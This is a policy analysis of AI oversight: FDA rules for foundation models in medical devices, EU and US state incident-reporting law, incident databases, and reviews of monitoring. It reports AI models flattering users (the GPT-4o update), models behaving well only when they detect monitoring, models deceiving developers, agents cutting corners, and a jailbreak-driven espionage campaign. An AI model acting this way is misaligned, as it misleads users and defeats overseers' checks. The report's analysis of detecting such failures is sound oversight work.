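Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the sources of change the FDA has identified. The manufacturer may update or retrain the software, the model may keep evolving in use, or the supplier may release a new version. The FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. In between, a predetermined change control plan could allow a new model if it passes the same benchmarks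 as the old one.

Such a plan works only if the manufacturer finds out about the change in time. The FDA asks how companies can detect changes, including through contracts and technical controls. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and keep the old version running for a fixed period. A nightly benchmark can detect a change that the supplier didn't announce, but only after some patients have used the new model. Dreyer proposed that hospitals track the device's current performance and that each change to the foundation model be validated separately.

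The benchmark also has to test more than factual accuracy. Suppose the supplier's update makes the model more likely to agree with users, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. The patient app might still answer every question about heart attacks correctly, yet agree with a patient who says his chest pain is probably indigestion. The FDA's proposed safety tests check whether the app avoids giving too much reassurance, so they might catch this failure if the test conversations include patients who push back.

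The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help it learn more about the models. The supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, including the source of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its commitments to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application, with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the FDA's system for drugs, in which a manufacturer of gel capsules can show the agency its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that the finished product was safe.

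The comparison with capsules has limits, because a file on a foundation model could soon be out of date, while a capsule's recipe may stay the same for years. Suppliers may also choose not to submit a file. The FDA mentions their "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices are probably a small part of their business. Innolitics thinks some suppliers would take part to attract device makers as customers. Device makers would probably benefit most from the supplier's commitment to announce updates, since a company that hears about a new model a month early can rerun its benchmarks before any patient uses the model.

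## Incident reporting under EU and US state law

The FDA's authority to require a manufacturer to report deaths depends on the product having a medical purpose. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so lawmakers who want its developer to report harm need another basis for requiring it.

Under the EU's AI Act, reporting duties can depend on what a system is for or on the model itself. The first kind applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses whether people can repay a loan. The second applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however people use them. California, New York and Illinois also base duties on the model, but the harm usually has to be far larger than under the EU law before a developer must report it.

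### Duties tied to a purpose

*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as people use it. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. *Article 3* defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

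This suits the car-loan score, which has one measurable purpose. Credit assessment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a bank can build the required monitoring plan into its existing procedures if those procedures protect people equally well. The chatbot that explains the bank's loans is probably not high-risk unless the bank uses it to judge who can have a loan. If the chatbot is not high-risk, the bank would need a monitoring plan for the score, which it already knows how to monitor, but not for the chatbot.

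The duty to report covers "serious incidents". The Act defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73*, also in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people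 in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

During an investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule matters more for generative AI than for credit-scoring systems, because the quickest way to test an explanation is often to edit the system prompt and see whether the fault disappears.

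A deployer may also have to report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the provider doesn't answer a deployer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A bank that buys its credit model from a small software company should therefore know how to file a report itself.

Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices and providers in some other sectors with equivalent rules report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report other harm under the older rules for their sector.

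### Duties tied to a model

*Article 55* of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Systemic risk means risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them.

The article contains no deadlines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code from July 2025, sets them for general-purpose AI (GPAI). A developer can follow the code or show that it complies with the Act in another way.

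The code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu repeats the two-, ten- and 15-day limits, adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, and specifies that harm to health can be mental. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). Each limit runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report explains the causes, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

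Developers who follow the code also have to look for incidents in sources beyond their own logs, such as police reports, the press, social media and research papers. They make it easier for companies that build on their models to report problems, and give independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards.

A reporting duty tied to the model suits generative AI better than one tied to particular uses, because it still applies when the model is used in ways nobody planned. But the developer often sees less than the deployer. If a bank's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer of the underlying model may learn of it only from the bank or a journalist.

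### What applies in December 2026

Only the duties tied to a model are in force. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also banned nudification systems, postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment and hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

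The amendment postpones the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk and regulates their design. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, there appear to be no high-risk systems for those articles to cover.

Systems already in use when the rules begin will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. A lender that launched a credit score in November 2027 could presumably use it for years without having to comply, unless routinely re-estimating the formula counts as a significant change.

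The amendment also changed who receives some reports. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Another company selling a similar tool built on OpenAI's model would normally report to a national authority.

The European Commission was due to issue final guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), almost eight weeks after that date. The draft describes reporting partly as an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns, but because reporting starts at the end of 2027, it will miss several generations of models.

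### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of systems with a listed purpose | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
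| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| First report due | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, according to PolicyRisk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

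Mayer Brown (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this injures or kills a person, a catastrophic risk leads to harm, or a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. A further kind involves a model deceiving its developer.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises "catastrophic" as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crime by an autonomous model or loss of control. If criminals used a model for 2,000 separate frauds that cost $600,000 each, the damage would total $1.2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. The California Assembly's analysis adds exclusions, including cases where the model only repeated information that people could find elsewhere.

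The report can be very short. According to the requirements reproduced by CounselStack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer sends the report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unlike a developer following the EU code, it doesn't have to explain the cause.

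State penalties are small compared with the EU's. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine a developer up to the same amount for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while $1 million is 0.005% of revenue.

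California also has few ways to discover an incident that a company does not report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Illinois comes closest to fixing this by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. If a company had investigated 40 suspected incidents and reported none, an auditor with access to the internal log could read about all 40. But the audits may only check that the company has the procedures it described.

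### Three events under these laws

The table applies the laws to three events from earlier sections, as if every rule were already in force.

| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations in *Fletcher v. Experian* | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | No | Only if the developer suspects that it seriously harmed someone | No |
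| Espionage campaign using Claude | No | Probably, within five days | No |

New York uses the same term as California and would probably give the same answers.

The invented quotations in *Fletcher* led to a $2,500 fine and some wasted time, which is not serious harm to property. The Act's high-risk list includes AI meant for judges, but not AI meant for lawyers. The code names a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a developer has to consider it when assessing a model, but doesn't have to report each false answer. The more than 2,000 similar court cases don't trigger reporting either, because each law applies its threshold to one incident at a time. Reporting could be required if an invented precedent led a court to deport somebody, since that might breach EU law on fundamental rights.

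All of these laws require developers to report harm, but a model that gets worse may not have harmed anyone yet. OpenAI could therefore have withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update without telling any authority. Under the EU code, it would have 10 days to report if it suspected "with reasonable likelihood" that the flattery had led to a user's death, and 15 days for serious damage to a user's mental health.

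Deciding when a suspicion is reasonable is difficult. Some people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans will die by suicide whatever it replies. If developers had to report every such death, most reports to the AI Office would have nothing to do with the model, but a developer that waited for proof might never report. Chatbots worsen the problem of applying the threshold uniformly, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already identified.

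California's law would not help here, since even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims, falls far below its threshold of 50.

The EU code explicitly includes cyberattacks in its five-day reporting rule. Anthropic needed about ten days to work out the extent of the espionage campaign, so it would have had to file a first report during its investigation. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, though, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in counts only if it also seriously harmed property or breached people's rights. Theft of personal data would probably meet that test, but it is less clear whether theft of industrial designs would.

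In California, the campaign would have met almost none of the criteria for a reportable incident, so Anthropic could have told the state nothing about it. The attackers used ordinary accounts and did not steal the model's weights. They deceived Claude, but the law covers models that deceive their developers. No known damage approached $1 billion, and people still directed part of the work.

### Three databases built on the news

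The public will see little of what companies report. CalMatters (2025) found that people can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions for state legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. If few incidents qualify, the summary will be nearly empty, and readers won't be able to tell whether incidents were rare or went unreported.

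For now, people outside government and AI companies mostly rely on three public collections of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group the articles about one event into a single entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. Because the MIT tracker adds no new events, a rise in both it and the AI Incident Database is not independent confirmation of a trend.

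In the appendix to its 2024 generative AI profile, NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and that operators of these public databases decided case by case what to include, sometimes based on the amount of media coverage. NIST's definition of an incident is broader than the EU's. It includes psychological harm and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it covers harm that occurs "in aggregate", as when a system discriminates against a whole group. A year of invented citations could count as an incident under this definition.

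A database's total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and a database records 1% of the harms. That makes 1,000 harms and ten recorded incidents. The next year, use doubles, the rate of harm falls to one use in 200,000, and journalists grow more interested, so the database records 3% of the harms. There are still 1,000 harms, but the database now records 30 of them, so recorded incidents triple even though the risk per use has halved.

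The unit of counting is also a problem, because a single entry can be one lawyer's brief or the 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok posted in nine days. Charlotin's collection of court filings at least does not depend on journalists, because it uses legal decisions.

The databases are good for learning that a failure is possible. A bank about to launch a chatbot can look up what went wrong elsewhere and turn each case into a test question. The databases are less reliable for detecting harm than the EU code implies when it refers developers to the press and to incident databases. They get most of their cases from the press, so harm that no journalist noticed could be missing from both.

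### Reporting near misses and totals

One proposal is to report near misses. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The GPT-4o update seems to qualify. Developers consider near misses when they reassess their risks, and when they report a serious incident, they include any pattern connected to it. They don't have to report a near miss on its own.

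Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential accounts of unsafe events from pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish honest mistakes. The scheme works partly because pilots know what a near miss looks like, but it is much less clear what counts as one for a chatbot.

A rule for AI could avoid that problem by requiring reports based on what the developer did. For example, a developer might have to file a report whenever it withdrew a model, restored an older version or switched off a feature for safety reasons. Nobody would have to guess what might have happened, and the rule would have covered the GPT-4o update and X's restrictions on Grok's images. But a company might hesitate to withdraw a bad update if doing so meant paperwork and publicity, so the report would have to be brief and carry no penalty.

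Another proposal is for developers to examine a random sample of conversations with each new model and publish the rate of certain failures. This would supply the denominator that the databases lack and cover failures that are individually too small to report. It is feasible, because OpenAI has already published such rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

Companies would be tempted to define failures in ways that made them look good, so a regulator would have to set the definitions and require each company to publish its detector's accuracy. Auditors of the kind Illinois will require could then reread part of the sample.

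### Cost and liability

Companies object that reporting takes skilled people away from an emergency in its first days. An event that met every definition could require a report to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within five days and to California within 15 days, each with different contents. The burden is greatest for small companies, but these laws mostly apply to developers that can afford to train the largest models. The EU code also allows smaller developers to give less detail in some other safety documents. A common form would reduce the work. The Commission has published a template for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), and US states could accept a copy of the completed form.

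Liability is harder to deal with. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing. But a thorough report under the EU code could still help a plaintiff, as a company's monitoring records could, because it contains the conversation, the safeguard that failed and the developer's own explanation. The developer therefore has a reason to write as little as possible, or to decide that a link to its model was never reasonably likely.

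If lawmakers make incident reports inadmissible in court, it would be fairer to protect only reports of near misses and aggregate figures. Protecting all reports would deprive victims of evidence about their own injuries. Nobody is hurt in a near miss, and a failure rate is weak evidence about any one person's case. The protection should not cover the underlying logs, because a company could then hide an embarrassing record by attaching it to a report.

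Confidentiality can also keep developers from learning about each other's failures. NASA removes names from its aviation reports and publishes many of them, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes, but California plans to publish only combined figures. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have once the Office of Emergency Services receives them. If the office doesn't tell other developers what went wrong, a second company could repeat a failure that had already been reported to the state.

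## Two 2026 reviews of monitoring practice

Incident reporting laws only help if somebody notices that a system has failed, and developers mostly rely on monitoring for that. For a 2026 review of how well monitoring works, NIST asked practitioners what they found difficult about it. For another review that year, researchers at two Australian universities searched the literature for evidence that monitoring tools are effective, and found very little for generative AI.

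### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted workshop comments and paper extracts into six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table gives the main gap or obstacle for each.

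| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few verified answers to compare outputs with, and no agreed thresholds |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered across separate parts of the infrastructure |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to the people who use it? | Little research on how people and systems change each other |
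| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Models that may behave well only when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | No settled measures of benefit, and incident logs that miss widely spread harm |

Thresholds are hard to set without ground truth. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline for performance, and wanted limits that would trigger a review when a system moved too far from it. Suppose a grader flags 8% of the replies from a bank's chatbot in its first month. The bank can treat 8% as normal and watch for changes, but if the chatbot was bad from the start, watching for changes won't reveal the problem. Credit scoring, by contrast, has customary thresholds for the population stability index, though they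 are crude.

The gap in human factors is harder to fill with better software. One participant wanted to document how people change their behaviour as they use these systems. A bank's customers might learn to phrase questions to get encouraging answers from the chatbot, or stop asking about fees after a few useless answers. If they stopped asking, the logs would contain fewer bad answers about fees, and the chatbot would appear to have improved. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

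Participants also described a problem that affects all six kinds of monitoring. They were unsure "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected" and who had the power to act. For example, if the share of flagged replies jumps to 11% on a Friday evening, the employee who sees the alert may not be allowed to switch the chatbot off. NIST's 2024 profile recommended setting criteria for shutting a system down but did not suggest any.

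Some of the obstacles had little to do with AI. Participants said that monitoring was expensive, customers might not pay for it, and qualified people were hard to hire. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a field study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Employees sometimes used AI through personal accounts, which their employers couldn't see. Participants also worried about the privacy of the people whose conversations they would have to read.

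All of this is opinion. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and the report does not show that one works better than another. The comments come from notes, not recordings, and NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops. A participant who says that no method exists may not have heard of it, and the report cites a paper which suggests that useful research may go unnoticed because it appears under other names. The literature search stopped in June 2025, so it missed more than a year of work on generative AI. The report is most useful as a list of problems that practitioners recognise.

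### 94 sources, nine live tests

In a review dated November 2026, Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence of effectiveness. They began with 7,186 search results, followed citations from the relevant ones, and ended with 94 sources about monitoring machine learning in real use. Of these, 37 were academic publications and 57 were grey literature (company websites, technical reports, blogs and preprints).

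Sixteen of the sources only report what practitioners do or find difficult. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on stored data, or with users in a controlled setting | 24 |
| Test in live use | 9 |

The 45 are mostly websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One company, Sentry, reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, that productivity rose by 10–15%, and that incidents took 20–30% less time to resolve. The review classes these benefits as claims because Sentry reports no formal evaluation. Other companies report how many teams they serve or that they have processed billions of outputs. These figures are evidence of sales, but they don't measure how many faults the tools missed.

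The count of 45 probably makes the evidence look somewhat worse than it is, because companies are unlikely to publish experiments on product pages and may have tested their tools privately. But a bank choosing between two tools can't use test results it hasn't seen.

Naveed and colleagues neither list all nine live tests nor compare their results, so it is harder to establish what the tests found. They cite four as examples: a framework for using machine learning in public policy, a data validation system called Data Sentinel, LinkedIn's AlerTiger, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to jailbreak a model. Only the last was built for generative AI. The others monitor predictive models or their input data.

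Eight of the review's nine live tests appeared in academic publications and one in grey literature. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 46 are grey literature and four are academic. So at most five of the nine live tests, and possibly only one, covered a generative system.

The figure of 46 out of 50 is an imperfect indication of the weakness, because researchers in this field often publish preprints first and the review counts those as grey literature however rigorous they are. A better indication is that 33 of the 50 are tool websites.

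The review also compares the problems that sources report with those that monitoring approaches try to solve:

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Missing ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| No accepted standards | 9 | 2 |

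Toolmakers and researchers seem to have concentrated on what software can measure. There are twice as many attempted solutions as complaints for drift, while the reverse is true of problems inside organisations. The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that it is hard to tell which part of a system caused a fault. Few approaches help with this, partly because none of the 94 sources covers a whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business.

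There is also less support for the work that follows an alert. Software now does most of the detection and alerting, but people still do most of the investigation, and the automatic responses are mainly blocking an output or retraining a model. A filter can block an abusive reply from the chatbot, but it can't identify why the chatbot has started inventing fee waivers, such as when somebody has deleted a page from its document collection.

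This agrees with what the workshop participants told NIST, but the two reviews are not independent, because Naveed and colleagues include the NIST report among their 94 sources. They also record 30 workshop participants, while NIST counted more than 200. After two pilot rounds, only one researcher extracted the data from each source, so there may be other errors. The gap between 45 and nine is too large for an error or two to change the overall picture.

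### Failures that agents can hide

The evidence is thinnest for agents, since every source in the review on monitoring how well agents carry out their tasks was grey literature. Agents are also harder to monitor than chatbots that only answer questions, because they take many steps and use tools. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Checking the steps one at a time may not reveal the error, because a later step can process a wrong input correctly.

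*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) introduces a term for failures that don't show up in any of the measurements in use. Of 36 publicly documented incidents, 53% were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. The percentage doesn't apply to AI failures in general, because the incidents came from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, which can't include failures that nobody discovered.

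Bajaj also cites Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) for the finding that no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of agent failure in production. The result in that paper is much weaker than the citation suggests. The table lists the seven kinds of failure and the metrics that Pandey considers able to detect each one in part or after a delay. AgentBench is a set of test tasks for agents, and MT-Bench uses a model to grade conversations.

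| Failure | Example | Partial or late detection |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake spreads | The system confuses two similar clients, and every later step correctly processes the wrong one | Accuracy, AgentBench |
| A tool returns old or incomplete data | A profile service times out, and the system uses stored values as if they were current | None |
| Outputs become repetitive | A recommender shows nearly the same content again and again | None |
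| Identical requests get different decisions | An access request succeeds in the app but fails when another program sends it | MT-Bench |
| The explanation is wrong | A risk system blames location for a decision that depended on behaviour | None |
| The system cuts corners when busy | It skips some of the data to meet a limit of 150 milliseconds | Accuracy |
| The system pursues the wrong goal | Clicks rise while fewer users come back | None |

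The figure "no more than two" comes from accuracy, which appears twice, while no other metric appears more than once. Pandey assigned these ratings by judgement and did not run the metrics on seven real failures. The examples reportedly come from systems that handle about a billion events a day, but the paper contains no measurements from those systems. Many of the examples involve ranking, recommendation or access decisions, which are closer to a credit score than to a chatbot. The experiments cover four of the seven failures and use synthetic data.

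The figures that Bajaj presents as empirical data came from one of those experiments. Pandey simulated five weeks with 100 outputs each. The outputs fell into 20 categories in the first week, eight in the third and three in the fifth, so diversity (the number of categories divided by the number of outputs) dropped from 0.20 to 0.03. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 because the simulation held it there.

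The experiment can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how it could. Accuracy is scored one output at a time, so it can stay the same while the outputs as a set become less diverse. Suppose a bank's agent suggests a savings account to each of 100 customers. In the first week it suggests 20 different accounts, and reviewers find 87 of the suggestions acceptable. By the fifth week it suggests only three accounts, all popular and easy to defend, and reviewers again accept 87. Accuracy hasn't changed, but customers who would have done better with one of the other 17 accounts no longer hear about them.

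Even a measure designed for this problem can miss it. Pandey also calculates a normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln(p) ÷ ln(K)

where p is each category's share of the outputs and K is the number of categories. The score is 1 if the outputs are spread evenly. In the last week, one category has about 60% of the outputs. If the other two have 20% each, the sum is 0.95. Dividing by ln(3), for the three categories that remain, gives 0.87, which is the score in the paper. The score in the healthy first week was 0.97, so the collapse looks like a mild dip. If K had stayed at the original 20, the score would have fallen to 0.32. A team that chose the first version could watch its system narrow to three answers without ever getting an alert.

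Another simulation concerns mistakes that spread from one step to the next. In a five-step task, the first step identifies a client with only 31% confidence, and the next four steps average 87.5%. The overall average is 76%, which might not cause concern, even though the later steps all depend on a first step that is probably wrong. Displaying the lowest confidence alongside the average would expose the problem. Pandey proposes a more complicated score, but the published formula gives 0.32 for this case and the results table gives 0.46, so a company should check the calculation before using the score.

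The simulation of a failing tool shows why small falls in accuracy are easy to miss. As the share of incomplete responses rose from 4% to 58%, simulated accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. A reviewer who checked 200 real decisions would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so a three-point fall could easily be chance. Counting incomplete responses would reveal the fault much sooner and needs no ground truth.

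### Testing a monitor

Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately adding faults to a system to test whether the monitor detects them, then tracking what happens after the alert. A bank could test its chatbot this way by replaying a month of old questions through a copy with added faults, so that no customer receives a faulty answer.

People who did not build the monitor should choose the faults and keep them secret, because a developer who picks the faults will tend to pick those the monitor was built to detect. Pandey's simulations have this weakness, since the same person designed the failures and the scores that detect them. The people choosing the faults might restore an outdated lending policy, make the account tool return yesterday's balance, or add an instruction to agree with the customer. Some of the faults should develop slowly, and some should occur together.

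Faults also have to be about as rare in the test as they are in real use. Suppose the bank tests the monitor on 200 faulty replies and 200 good ones, and it flags 160 of the faulty replies and four of the good ones. About 98% of its flags are correct. But if one reply in 1,000 is faulty in real use, then among 100,000 replies the monitor would flag 80 faulty ones and about 2,000 good ones, and only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The test also needs far more good replies than faulty ones, because 200 good replies are too few to measure the rate of false alarms reliably.

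In the same example, the monitor misses 20 faulty replies among the roughly 98,000 it does not flag. An employee who read 500 of the unflagged replies at random would have a 10% chance of finding any of the 20. Planting faults is therefore the only practical way to measure how many rare ones the monitor misses. Reading unflagged replies is still worthwhile because it can turn up common faults that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers of the coffee-ordering agent found defects this way that the automatic system had missed.

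Time to detection should be measured from the start of each fault, and the measure should count faults that nobody found. Suppose the bank plants ten faults at the start of a 30-day test, and the monitor finds six after one day each and never finds the other four. A supplier could truthfully advertise an average detection time of one day. If each fault would mislead 50 customers a day in real use, the six found faults would affect 300 customers, while the four missed faults would affect 6,000 over the 30 days.

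The last part of the test is about people's decisions, which the studies in the review rarely measured. The bank could give the same planted faults to two groups of employees, one with the monitor's alerts and the other with only the usual logs and complaints. It would compare how long each group took to find the cause, whether they chose the right remedy, and how many bad replies went out in the meantime. The exercise should include false alarms, to see whether employees switch off a chatbot that is working properly. If the two groups do equally well, the monitor hasn't helped the bank, even if its alerts are accurate.

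Such a test is expensive, and part of the result goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. The bank could run the exercise with employees once a year and repeat only the automatic part after each update. A replay also can't reproduce how customers would react to a different reply, so the bank would still need to check a sample of live conversations. Smaller companies that can't afford any of this could ask the supplier of a monitoring tool how many planted faults it missed for another client, and how many false alarms it raised at a realistic rate of faults. Judging by the review, many suppliers haven't published these figures.
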